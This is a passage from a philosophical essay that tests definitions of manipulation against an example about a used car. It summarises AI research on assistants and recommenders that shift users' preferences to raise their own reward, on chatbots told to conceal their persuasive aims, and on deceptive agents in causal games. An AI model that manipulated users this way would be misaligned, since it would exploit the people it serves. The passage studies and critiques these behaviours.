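Bad reasons can also cause harm later. A week after cancelling, Ana finds another car of the same model, with the same weak gearbox and a clean crash history. If she had read the mechanic's report, she would have known to avoid it. But she thinks the crash was the problem with the first car, so she buys the second. A test based only on Saturday's decision would miss this harm from her brother's lie.

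### Comparing finer outcomes

A defender can reply that decisions are too coarse a measure, and that we should also compare people's beliefs, reasons, confidence and timing. A message would then be manipulative if and only if at least one of these would have been different without it. There is some precedent for this. According to Noggle, the political theorist Alan Ware required a manipulator to change something about the other person, which could be their choice, their reasons for it or the weight of those reasons. *Modulated feelings* (Fischer and Illies, 2018) describes manipulation as making someone more likely to choose a certain end, which can happen even if they don't choose it.

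Looking at finer outcomes, such as beliefs, reasons and emotions, catches several cases that the original test misses. When Ana cancels because of the insurance, she also has a false belief about a crash. When she cancels without reading the report, her reason is different. Finer outcomes also help where no decision is at stake. Renzo notes that people can manipulate others into mistaken beliefs or uncalled-for emotions without trying to affect what they do. If Ana's brother made her feel worthless for buying the car, long after it was too late to return it, finer outcomes would include that feeling.

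The finer test gets other cases right only by luck. The brother's lie makes Ana cancel on Friday instead of Saturday, which counts as a difference, but it would be strange if his guilt depended on those few hours. When Ana checks the records and finds no crash, her beliefs about the car stay the same, but she learns that her brother lies. Under the test, that new, true belief would be enough to make his call manipulative.

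The finer test wrongly counts many more honestly influenced people as manipulated. When the doctor gave the 100 kidney patients the true base rate, the original test wrongly counted 20 of them. If the figure was new to all 100, they all now have a new belief, and the finer test counts every one of them. It gives the same result for the invented statistic if everyone believes it, so it still can't distinguish the two calls. Honest persuasion is supposed to change beliefs and reasons, so the more of these changes the test includes, the more honest persuasion it misclassifies as manipulation.

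### Manipulating and trying to manipulate

Another reply is that "manipulate" is a success word, like "persuade" or "deceive". We can't persuade people who remain unconvinced, and "he tried to manipulate her, but it didn't work" is good English. The defender can therefore say that in the case where Ana checked the records and bought the car, her brother only tried to manipulate her, and that trying can be wrong too.

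This is a reasonable way to use the word, and it deals with the failed attempt. English has separate verbs for lying and deceiving, so we can say that someone lied without deceiving anyone, but we use "manipulate" for both the attempt and its success. Noggle treats acting manipulatively as the basic idea, while a defender of the test could start with being manipulated. The choice matters little as long as we say which we mean. EU consumer law can treat a commercial practice as unfair if it is likely to change consumers' decisions, without proof that it did.

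The defender still has to explain what makes an attempt manipulative. If manipulating people means changing their decisions, attempting to manipulate them means trying to change their decisions. By that definition, a brother who reads Ana an honest mechanic's report and fails to convince her has attempted to manipulate her. To avoid this conclusion, the defender must say something about the method. The philosopher Joel Rudinow did so in 1978, defining attempted manipulation as trying to influence someone's behaviour through deception or pressure, or by playing on a supposed weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his definition.

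Definitions based on attempts also have a drawback, because they make intentions central, and Noggle admits that intentions are hard to establish. To decide whether Smith manipulated Jones by making him angry, we would need to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects to have.

The success-word reply doesn't help with the other cases either. When the brother lies before the cousin can, Ana believes him and cancels because of what he said. He has succeeded by any ordinary standard, so this is not a mere attempt. The same is true when his lie replaces a good reason with a bad one.

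Whether an influence is honest and whether it changes a decision are separate questions, so all four combinations are possible. In the table below, the columns show whether the decision changed, which is all the changed-decision test can detect. Ana's complaint against her brother depends on whether his influence was honest, which the rows show.

| | Decision changed | Decision unchanged |
|---|---|---|
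| **Honest** | Ana's brother reads her the mechanic's report. She would have bought the car, but now she cancels. | Her brother tells her he is worried about the brakes, and he has good reason to be. She has already budgeted for new ones and buys the car as planned. |
| **Manipulative** | Her brother invents a crash. She would have bought the car, but now she cancels. | Her brother invents a crash and she believes him. She cancels, as she would have done anyway because of the insurance. |

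## Would a different comparison rescue the test?

A defender of the changed-decision test could keep the comparison but replace D(0), the decision Ana would have made without her brother's call. We might ask what Ana would have decided if she had understood how the call was working on her, if she had known all the facts, or if the influence had been neutral. We might also ask whether she approves of the call afterwards, or what would have happened if the message had been the same but the car had been worse.

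### Knowing how the influence works

Under an awareness test, a message is manipulative if and only if the person would have decided differently had they known how it was influencing them. Alan Strudler came close to this test in 2005. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation quotes his view that it is enough for manipulation that a chain of events changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". The European Commission's guidance on the AI Act also refers to people who are "fully aware" of an influence.

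The test works well for two of the brother's calls. If Ana had known he made up the crash, she would have bought the car. When he reads her the mechanic's report, she knows how he is trying to change her mind, and she cancels anyway. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment that also fits the test, in which 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. The beliefs of those who saw live notices naming its tactics and aim moved 78% less towards that aim than other participants' beliefs did.

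But people also reject good advice when they learn where it comes from. If the mechanic were Ana's ex-husband, she would throw away anything she knew he had written. So if her brother left out the mechanic's name, an accurate report would count as manipulation under the awareness test.

Experiments with AI-written text show that the source can matter, though their results conflict. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes a study in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as written by an AI than when the same arguments carried a human label. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, found no such effect overall. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, after correcting any factual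 errors in it. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference whether the label named an expert AI, a human expert or nobody. Older readers, however, responded about three points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. Under the awareness test, the same corrected text could therefore count as manipulative for a 70-year-old reader but not for a 30-year-old.

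The result also depends on which fact about the influence people learn. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that this was its goal. People who saw no label moved 12.6 points towards the policy, and people who saw an "AI-generated" label moved 13.1. People learned little from the label, since at least 98% of participants in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. Another group moved only 6.3 points after seeing the label and also reading the chatbot's instructions, including the one to conceal its goal.

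The chatbot was identical for all three groups, so learning its purpose removed about half of its effect. Some participants may have reasoned that a campaign picks the facts that suit it, which is a good reason for caution. Others may have dismissed sound arguments because they came from a campaign. The smaller shift doesn't show how often each happened, or whether the chatbot said anything misleading.

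The awareness test also misses manipulation that people notice. A patient may know that the doctor is guilt-tripping him and still go for the scan. The Stanford entry makes the same point about nagging and peer pressure, which are hard to miss. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of a "roach motel", a design that makes a service easy to join and hard to leave. Customers trying to cancel often know what the company is doing. The paper also objects on moral grounds to defining manipulation as hidden. If exposing manipulation ended it, the obvious remedy would be to teach victims to spot it, but it may be better to regulate the people doing it.

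Nudges are a more disputed case. A nudge steers people by changing how a choice is arranged, without banning any option or using financial incentives. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "work best in the dark". Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, tested this idea by combining 117 results from 23 publications, with 15,855 participants. Telling people about a nudge did not weaken it. Disclosed nudges had a slightly larger effect on behaviour, by 0.12 standard deviations, but not in the studies that also had a group with no nudge. About 88% of the results concerned defaults, the options that take effect if people do nothing, so we know much less about other kinds of nudge. Only two of the studies took place outside a laboratory or the internet.

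Under the awareness test, any default that still works after people are told about it is free of manipulation. A default that adds useless insurance to every order would pass, as long as customers who read the notice still don't bother to untick the box.

It is also hard to find out what people were aware of. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that users can be wrong about how a system works, and that asking whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes. Hidden influence is still worth looking for, because people can't easily resist what they don't notice. But secrecy is only one way to manipulate someone, and good advice isn't manipulative just because the listener would have disliked its author.

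### Knowing all the facts

We could instead compare Ana's decision, D(m), with D(I), the decision she would have made if she had known every fact relevant to the choice. Under this full-information test, m is manipulative if and only if D(m) ≠ D(I).

This comparison gives the right answer in some cases where the original test failed. The doctor who kept quiet about the dye now counts as a manipulator. So does the brother who lied before the cousin could, because Ana would have bought the car if she had been informed.

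The full-information test wrongly counts honest mistakes as manipulation. A mechanic might misread a gauge and tell Ana that a sound gearbox is failing. She trusts him and cancels, although she would have bought the car if she had known the truth. He owes her an apology, and perhaps the price of a second inspection, but he didn't manipulate her. The test would also count every doctor who gave the best advice of the day as a manipulator if later research showed that the advice was wrong.

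The test can also miss manipulation that involves a lie. If the gearbox really is failing, Ana would cancel even knowing the facts, so by this test her brother's invented crash doesn't count as manipulation.

The test could also require the influencer to know that the belief or reason they offer is faulty. According to the Stanford entry, some philosophers who define manipulation as a kind of trickery look at whether the influencer regards the belief or reason as faulty, while others look at whether it is in fact faulty. The added requirement would clear the mechanic. But once we know that the brother said something he knew to be false, we can already object to that without working out what an informed Ana would have done.

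The comparison also shouldn't require Ana to know "every fact". Suppose she buys the car after a friend admires its colour, and a better car comes up for sale the following week. A fully informed Ana would have waited, so the test would count the friend's compliment as manipulation. An informed decision is a reasonable standard for judging how good a choice was, and the Cochrane reviewers used something like it for decision aids, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone manipulated the person who chose.

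### Approving afterwards

People often judge influence in hindsight. A man whose friend talks him out of driving home drunk may be furious that night and grateful in the morning. His gratitude suggests an endorsement test, under which an influence is manipulative if and only if the person would object to it afterwards.

The main problem is that manipulation can produce the approval. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an imagined user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied, though the outcome would have horrified her when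 she made the request.

They also give a numerical example of the problem. A system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. As he is now, he never wants to see them, but if he came to believe them, he would always want to see more. At each step, the system's score depends on how Bob feels about its action at that moment. Showing him a conspiracy theory scores −100 the first time and +100 each time after that. After three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and it keeps growing. A system that maximises this total will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and he will eventually approve of what it does.

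Judging everything by people's original wishes would protect Bob but fail others. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy Charlie's current preferences. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, although he might have come to question them on his own.

People can also regret honest influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to try, but he would dislike living as a poet. If the assistant tells him only the truth, including that he may be unhappy, it doesn't manipulate him, however much he later regrets listening.

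When people object to an influence afterwards, that is useful evidence, because they may have learned something about it that they couldn't see at the time. Their approval is weaker evidence, since the influence itself may have caused it.

### Comparing with a neutral influence

Ana's brother could have stayed silent, but it isn't always obvious what the absence of an influence would be. A recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos to show each user, has to show something. AI researchers have therefore tried to build a neutral baseline, b, and compare what people do under m with what they would have done under b. Under the simplest neutral-baseline test, m is manipulative if and only if D(m) ≠ D(b).

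*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to changes in taste. The researchers trained a model on users' past choices to predict how their preferences would change under a new recommender. They then compared the predicted changes with two baselines: the users' initial preferences, and the preferences they would develop with a recommender that picks items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Ideally, they would have compared users with "omniscient" ones who could consider all the content and had full control over how their tastes developed, but no such users exist.

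For each item a user chooses, the method compares how much the user values it now with how much they would have valued it under the baseline preferences. A large gap suggests that the system has changed the user to suit the content.

They tested the method on simulated users. A system trained only to maximise long-term engagement scored 7.49 for engagement, but its choices scored −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences and −1.09 by the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. Adding these two baseline scores to the training objective lowered engagement to 5.28 and raised the baseline scores to 6.21 and 4.57.

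The method is meant to flag changes that deserve a closer look, and its designers acknowledge that it will penalise harmless ones too. Neither baseline, people's initial state or a random recommender, is neutral. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that the initial state is a poor standard because many changes are good for people, such as becoming better informed through a news recommender. A random recommender's picks depend on what is available. If most of a site's videos are celebrity gossip, random picks will mostly be gossip, and a system that introduces people to anything else will look suspicious.

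In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose instead to stop a system from gaining anything by manipulating people. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it on purpose. A person's political beliefs could be an example.

In their simplest illustration, a robot tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but somebody is standing on the short path, and the robot can push them into the river. An ordinary learning system does this and collects 10 points. Under a path-specific objective, the designers calculate the reward as if the person were still standing on the path, whatever the robot does. Pushing the person then gains nothing, so the robot goes the long way.

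A designer could treat a sales chatbot similarly. The chatbot earns a reward when a customer buys, and one causal path to a sale runs through the customer's fear. The designer would calculate the reward as if that fear had stayed at its default level, so frightening people would bring no extra reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the kind of incentive this removes. The chatbot has an incentive to control the customer's fear if setting that fear separately from everything else the chatbot affects would change its reward.

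This improves on the changed-decision test because it separates influence that a system uses to get its reward from influence that is a side effect. But side effects can also do harm. In a simulated recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences without stopping it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulation assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see.

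Researchers have also defined deception using structural causal games, which are diagrams of what each player knows, decides and gains. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, explain one such definition, which Ward developed with other colleagues. In one of their games, a defender is strong nine times out of ten. The opponent wants to attack only a weak defender but can't see whether the defender is strong. The defender gets 2 points for avoiding an attack. A weak defender also gets 1 point for retreating, but retreating reveals its weakness and leads the opponent to attack. It therefore scores 1 if it retreats and 2 if it stands its ground and the opponent takes it for strong.

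The weak defender deceives its opponent if three things are true:

- It intentionally causes the opponent's decision.
- The opponent has a false belief, in this case that the defender is strong.
- The defender doesn't share that belief.

The definition identifies beliefs and intentions from behaviour. The opponent believes that the defender is strong if it acts as it would if it saw a strong defender, and would have acted differently if it saw a weak one. To check the defender's intention, we imagine that the opponent was never going to attack. A weak defender would then retreat and score 3, so it must have stood its ground to prevent the attack.

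This definition doesn't count the honest mechanic as a deceiver, because he believes his own report. But it has a problem when the lie makes no difference to the decision. If Ana has already decided to cancel because of the insurance, she would cancel whether she saw proof of a crash or proof that there had never been one. For that decision, the definition implies that she doesn't believe in the crash, and therefore that her brother hasn't deceived her. The definition also covers only deception, so it doesn't apply to guilt trips.

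Sahbane and colleagues tried two ways of preventing deception. The first trained the defender as if its move could not affect the opponent's decision, which made the defender honest. But in another game, where a player could score only by influencing its partner's bet, the same training left that player with nothing to learn, because it removed helpful influence along with the deceptive kind. The second method checked each new strategy for deception and kept only the honest ones. It worked in both games, but it has to start from a strategy already known to be safe.

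### Why the baseline is a moral choice

The mathematics of these methods doesn't determine which baseline to use. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using how things would go under a policy the designers trust, how things usually go, or how they are now. Designers also have to decide what to protect. In the recommender simulation, they protected users' preferences but let the system build up users' loyalty, on the assumption that it is wrong to try to change people's preferences but fine to win their loyalty with good service. That assumption is sensible, but it is a moral judgment. Likewise, the ice cream example seems obvious only because we already think the person has a right to stand on the path.

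Carroll, Foote and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Bob. They say that deciding which of his preferences should count "entails a normative choice". They also show that the same rewards as in the conspiracy theory example can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome. Bob might refuse to read anything about an illness he has, then be glad of the information once he starts. Most of us would feel differently about the system that got him reading in that case. They compared eight ways of deciding which preferences count and found flaws in all of them. Some lead to unwanted influence, while others are so cautious that in many situations the system's best option is to do nothing.

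The best baseline for Ana's case is probably an honest brother who tells her what he knows about the car. The invented crash changes the decision she would have made after talking to him, and the mechanic's report doesn't. But to describe this honest brother, we need to know which kinds of influence are honest, and the test was supposed to identify those.

### Changing the merits instead of the message

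We can also keep the influencer and change the quality of the option. The reason-sensitivity of an influence is the degree to which it moves people towards an option when it is good and not when it is bad. A simple way to measure it is:

reason-sensitivity = (share choosing X when X is good) − (share choosing X when X is bad).

Suppose two advisers each talk to 200 people who are thinking of buying a used car. Half are looking at a car with a sound gearbox and half at one with a failing gearbox, but they can't tell which. Without advice, 40% of each half would buy. The honest adviser tells each person what a mechanic found. The manipulator falsely tells everyone that another buyer is on the way.

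| | Buy when the gearbox is sound | Buy when the gearbox is failing | Reason-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| Honest adviser | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| Manipulator | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

A researcher who studied only the sound cars would find that both advisers raised sales by 20 points. But the honest adviser puts most people off the failing cars, while the manipulator sells almost as many failing cars as sound ones.

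This comparison comes closer than the others to what people dislike about manipulation, which is that it would have worked just as well if the choice had been bad. It fits the philosopher Moti Gorin's theory that manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons. It is also practical for AI systems, because testers can give a model two versions of a case that differ only in whether the option is good.

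An adviser's score should still be compared with what people manage on their own. Without any adviser, buyers who bring their own mechanic might buy 55% of the sound cars and 20% of the failing ones, a reason-sensitivity of 35 points. If the manipulator's false deadline rushes them into skipping the inspection and this falls to 2, the manipulator has done much more damage than you could tell from the score of 2 alone.

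A low score also doesn't prove manipulation. An enthusiast who sincerely believes that this model never breaks down might persuade 60% of people to buy in both cases, which gives a score of zero. He isn't manipulating them, but he isn't helping them tell the cars apart either. The test also requires someone to decide which options are good, which is easy enough for gearboxes but much harder for careers or votes, where the answer depends on what each person values.

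### The benevolent manipulator

The hardest case for reason-sensitivity is a manipulator who means well. Suppose a third adviser knows which gearboxes are failing and wants everyone to end up with a good car. She lies to all 200 people. When the gearbox is sound, she says another buyer is on the way, and when it is failing, she invents a crash. If the gearbox is sound, 90% of people buy the car, compared with 5% if it is failing, so her reason-sensitivity is 85 points, nearly twice the honest adviser's.

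Their choices depend on the state of the gearbox, but only because she knows about it. If she is wrong about a car, they can't tell, because nothing she tells them is about the real problem.

Even when good results justify manipulating someone, it remains manipulation, and a test for manipulation should be able to detect it. Some people may feel that she did nothing wrong, since almost everyone was better off. But the Stanford entry notes that if manipulation were wrong only because it harms people, then manipulating people for their own good could never be even slightly wrong, a conclusion few, if any, philosophers defend. In the entry's example, a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers. The student may be glad she took it and still wish the teacher had just told her why it was worth taking.

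Keeping the benevolent manipulator's words the same while changing the gearbox would not distinguish her from the honest adviser. If she said that another buyer was on the way when the gearbox was failing, people would buy the car just as readily, so her reason-sensitivity would fall to about zero. His would too, because people would still believe him if he said that the mechanic had found nothing wrong, and they would buy the car. His statement would be false only in this imagined case, whereas hers is already false. To find that out, we have to compare what each of them said with the facts.

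## What do philosophers think makes an influence manipulative?

If Ana's brother invented a crash, we can expose the lie by comparing what he said with the facts. But he could also pressure her without saying anything false, by sulking or calling repeatedly until she gave in. Philosophers have looked for a feature that these tactics share with lies and that honest persuasion lacks.

To compare their answers, suppose that the gearbox is failing, as the brother knows, and that he could stop Ana from buying the car in any of six ways:

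- He reads her the mechanic's report.
- He warns her, accurately, that a gearbox in this state can lock up on the motorway.
- He tells her that he is worried about her driving the car, and he is.
- He invents a crash in the car's history.
- He makes her feel guilty by going over everything he has done for her.
- He nags her, calling every twenty minutes to tell her not to buy it.

Most people would call the first three honest and the last three manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation sorts most accounts into three rough groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

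### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. For example, a shopping app might learn when a customer feels lonely and send her offers then. She can't weigh an influence she doesn't notice, which helps explain why many people think manipulation undermines autonomy, the ability to govern one's own life.

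On this account, the three honest calls aren't manipulative, because the brother hides nothing in them. The invented crash is manipulative, since Ana doesn't know that he made it up. But like the awareness test in section 4, the account fails to count the guilt trip and the nagging as manipulative.

One reply is that the manipulator hides an intention, even when the influence itself is obvious. The philosopher Radim Belohrad argued in 2019 that manipulators always pretend to have intentions other than their real ones. The Stanford entry gives the counterexample of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone and doesn't hide wanting one. Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to deny their intentions plausibly. But the teenager's nagging would work just as well if nobody believed the denial.

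Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so researchers would need experiments to show that manipulative technology reduces autonomy.

### Bypassing reason or making it worse

A more literal idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning altogether. If a subliminal message to drink Coke worked the way people imagine, someone who saw it would buy a Coke without thinking about it. According to the Stanford entry, people almost certainly exaggerate the power of such messages. None of the six calls bypasses Ana's reasoning. She thinks about the crash, the favours and the endless calls before she gives in, so on this view her brother never manipulated her.

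Joseph Raz described manipulation more loosely, as something that "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". This seems to fit the last three calls, but we still need to know which influences do this. If all non-rational influences do, then dressing up for an interview is manipulative, because a suit worn once is poor evidence of what someone is like every day. Appeals to the Golden Rule would often count too, because they ask people to imagine how they would feel if someone treated them the same way. Accepting some feelings as rational doesn't help much, because we would still have to say which ones, as section 1 noted.

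Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that manipulators intentionally use non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. On this view, the warning and the worry are not manipulative, because fear of a real danger helps Ana think about the right thing. The guilt trip makes her deliberation worse, and so does the nagging if it wears her down. The invented crash is harder to classify, because Ana may reason well from the false information.

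Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, describes manipulation that improves a decision. A severely depressed patient has settled views about her treatment, but her depression makes it hard to act on them. Her doctor frames the figures in the way most likely to get her to choose what she would want when well. Gorin thinks the doctor manipulates her even though the framing helps her act on her own judgment. He doesn't think the doctor acts wrongly, and readers who disagree that this is manipulation may be assuming that manipulation is always wrong. If Gorin is right, manipulation often makes someone's deliberation worse but doesn't have to.

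### Failing to track reasons

In Gorin's best-known case, Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives, so he quotes Scripture in his speeches, although he doubts that God exists. The voters conclude that he is like them and vote for him. Jones relies on their reasoning rather than bypassing it, because his plan works only if they notice the quotations and draw the conclusion he wants.

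One could answer that Jones still corrupts the voters' reasoning by giving them a false belief about him. So Gorin offers two cases in which people have good reasons for what they do:

- Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To win your trust, they spend the time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. They then have to leave the country and never tell the lie.
- A candidate called Green cares only about global warming, but most voters dislike her climate policy. On every other issue she adopts whatever position is most popular and argues for it well. She wins, and then concentrates on the climate. Gorin adds that the popular policies could also be the right ones.

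Gorin thinks that in both cases people follow good reasons but are still manipulated. His own account, which the Stanford entry quotes, is that manipulation deliberately "fails to track reasons". Jones and Green choose what to say because it wins votes, regardless of whether it gives voters a good reason.

On this account, even the mechanic's report could be manipulative. Suppose Ana's brother reads it to her only because he wants her to keep the money and lend it to him. The report is true and she needs to hear it. Most of us would probably call him selfish, but it is much harder to say he manipulated her. Gorin's cases seem more convincing because each contains something else to object to. The first person is preparing a lie, and Green doesn't tell voters about the plan that matters most to her, though they could reasonably expect to hear about it. If a candidate argued for good policies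 only to get elected, and then carried them out, the voters would have much less to complain about.

Renzo focuses on the person being manipulated, and argues that manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons rather than switching it off. If Ana's brother knocked her out on Saturday morning, he would stop her from buying the car, but he wouldn't have manipulated her. Tom Sawyer, by contrast, manipulates his friends by pretending to enjoy painting his aunt's fence, so that they decide for themselves to paint it. Renzo distinguishes the reasons people actually have from those they appear to have. Manipulators deliberately make the two differ, so that the harder their victims try to act on their reasons, the further they go wrong.

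In a 2025 paper that the Stanford entry discusses, Renzo uses this to explain why manipulation is wrong even when it benefits people. Manipulators use a person's capacity to act on reasons as a means to their own ends. Even if her brother's end is for Ana to get a good car, he has imposed that end on her instead of leaving her to pursue it.

This account handles the invented crash and the guilt trip well, since both give Ana an apparent reason that she doesn't really have. Nagging is less clear, because by calling every twenty minutes, her brother gives her a real reason to give in, since doing so will stop the calls. Renzo could reply that this is the wrong reason for choosing a car, but he would then have to specify which reasons should guide the choice, which is the difficulty for accounts of this kind described in section 1.

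### Trickery and mistakes

In his 1996 account, which section 3 used for failed attempts, Noggle compares a person's mind to a set of levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters, and emotions should suit the situation. Manipulators try to move the levers away from those settings. A year earlier, Claudia Mills gave a similar account of reasons, in which manipulators knowingly offer "bad reasons, disguised as good." Anne Barnhill added in 2014 that an influence is manipulative only if falling short of the ideals typically goes against the person's own interests, or probably does in the circumstances.

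Trickery accounts fit Iago very well, because he gives Othello false beliefs, unfounded suspicions and a rage that the facts don't justify. By these accounts, the invented crash is also manipulative, as is the guilt trip, which makes Ana feel guiltier than she should, but the three honest calls are not.

Nagging is again a problem, because Ana may end the evening with true beliefs about the car and reasonable irritation with her brother. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* gives a similar example, in which Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he has made. He is manipulating her, but he needn't be trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion.

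Klenk also describes a politician who makes sexist remarks to provoke his opponents. They respond angrily, as he hoped, and their anger drives undecided voters to his side. Anger is a reasonable response to sexism, so he has used their good judgment against them without trying to make their emotions fall short of any ideal.

Gorin finds a tension in Mills's account. Mills observes that manipulators treat reasons as tools, and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. But a manipulator who cares only about results will also use a good reason when it works as well as a bad one.

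In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to explain trickery and pressure, such as nagging, with a single account. According to the Stanford entry, his "Mistake Account" defines manipulation as influence that works by getting people to make a mistake. One kind of mistake is adopting a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Another is acting against one's own better judgment, which philosophers call akrasia. If Ana still thinks she should buy the car but doesn't because she can't face another call from her brother, she makes the second kind of mistake, and on Noggle's account her brother has manipulated her.

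The Mistake Account gives the expected result for all six calls if nagging works in this way, but it may not. Ana might sensibly decide that one used car isn't worth a ruined weekend. She would then be following her own judgment, and her brother would have manipulated her without causing a mistake. Mark's wife may also be right to eat the lunch. The Stanford entry cites Cohen's doubts about whether pressure works through akrasia, and says it remains to be seen whether Noggle's claim will convince people.

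### Pressure

Other philosophers treat pressure as a form of manipulation in its own right. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug to avoid upsetting his doctor. He could refuse, but only with some difficulty. They placed such cases between rational persuasion and coercion. In 1992, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver argued that pressure becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that we couldn't reasonably expect any rational person to resist them.

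Pressure explains why the guilt trip and the nagging are manipulative, but the invented crash needn't involve any. The Stanford entry points out that most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that some manipulation works through pressure. They treat non-coercive pressure as sufficient for manipulation, but not necessary.

Even that may be too strong. A seller who truthfully tells Ana that the price will go up on Monday puts pressure on her to decide, but we wouldn't normally call this manipulation. The brother's sincere worry could also put pressure on her, if she cancels partly to spare him. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition covered both deception and pressure, but it counted pressure only when the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that will make it hard to resist. By that definition, the seller isn't manipulating Ana unless he has noticed that she panics about deadlines and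 is using that to pressure her.

Definitions that count either trickery or pressure as manipulation cover more cases than definitions that count only one. But they don't explain what the two have in common that makes both manipulation. Patricia Greenspan suggested that manipulation has "a foot in both" coercion and deception. Many manipulators do combine them, but the brother can nag or lie without doing both.

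Marcia Baron looked for the common element in the manipulator's character. Her idea that manipulativeness is a vice of excess (section 2) covers both people who trick others and people who wear them down. But it is too broad, because coercion is also excessive influence, and so is giving one good argument after another to somebody who has asked you to stop. According to the Stanford entry, such persistent arguing is not manipulation.

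### Not caring whether the method reveals reasons

Klenk thinks that most accounts pay too much attention to what manipulators intend and too little to what they fail to care about. In his view, manipulators choose a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons. He compares this with Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that shows no concern for whether it is true. Klenk's account has two conditions, and an influencer who fails either one manipulates:

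1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the other person, the influencer would have chosen a different one.
2. If the influencer chose a method, that method would reveal reasons.

He adds the second condition because some methods, such as a written proof, always reveal reasons, so the first condition alone would never rule them out. A method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what their reasons support because they recognise those reasons. Pictures and displays of emotion can do this too, so the brother's warning and his worry can both count as revealing reasons.

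The first condition is a counterfactual, like D(0), but it concerns the brother's choice of method, not Ana's decision. If he would still have read her the report in a case where the mechanic had never looked at the car but she would have trusted it anyway, he fails the condition and manipulates her, even when the report is genuine. Like Gorin, Klenk accepts that true and relevant words can be manipulative. One of his examples is a politician who wins office with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about the environment.

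But Klenk doesn't require influencers to care about other people's goals. Someone who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine may not care about the health of the people who walk past. They still aren't manipulating those people, because they chose the poster to inform them.

Klenk's account identifies all three manipulative calls. It can also explain unintentional manipulation. The Stanford entry describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks are neglecting her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan can be manipulating them without consciously intending to. Such cases are harder to fit into Renzo's account, which requires intentional interference.

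The main drawback of Klenk's account is that it counts a great deal of ordinary life as manipulation. For example, parents often just want a small child to put her shoes on, and they use whatever works. Klenk accepts that this is manipulation but says it needn't be wrong. He adds that we expect parents to give more reasons as their children grow up. His position is consistent, but it relies heavily on a separate theory of when manipulation is wrong.

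The table applies each account to the six calls. The philosophers who proposed them might dispute some of the results.

| Account of manipulation | Report | Warning | Worry | Invented crash | Guilt trip | Nagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Bypassing reason completely | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Making deliberation worse | no | no | no | unclear | yes | yes, if it wears her down |
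| Failing to track reasons | depends on motive | depends on motive | depends on motive | yes | yes | yes |
| Interfering with responses to reasons | no | no | no | yes | yes | unclear |
| Trickery | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Causing mistakes | no | no | no | yes | yes | only if she acts against her own judgment |
| Pressure | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
| Not caring about revealing reasons | depends on motive | depends on motive | depends on motive | yes | yes | yes |

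### Whose standard counts?

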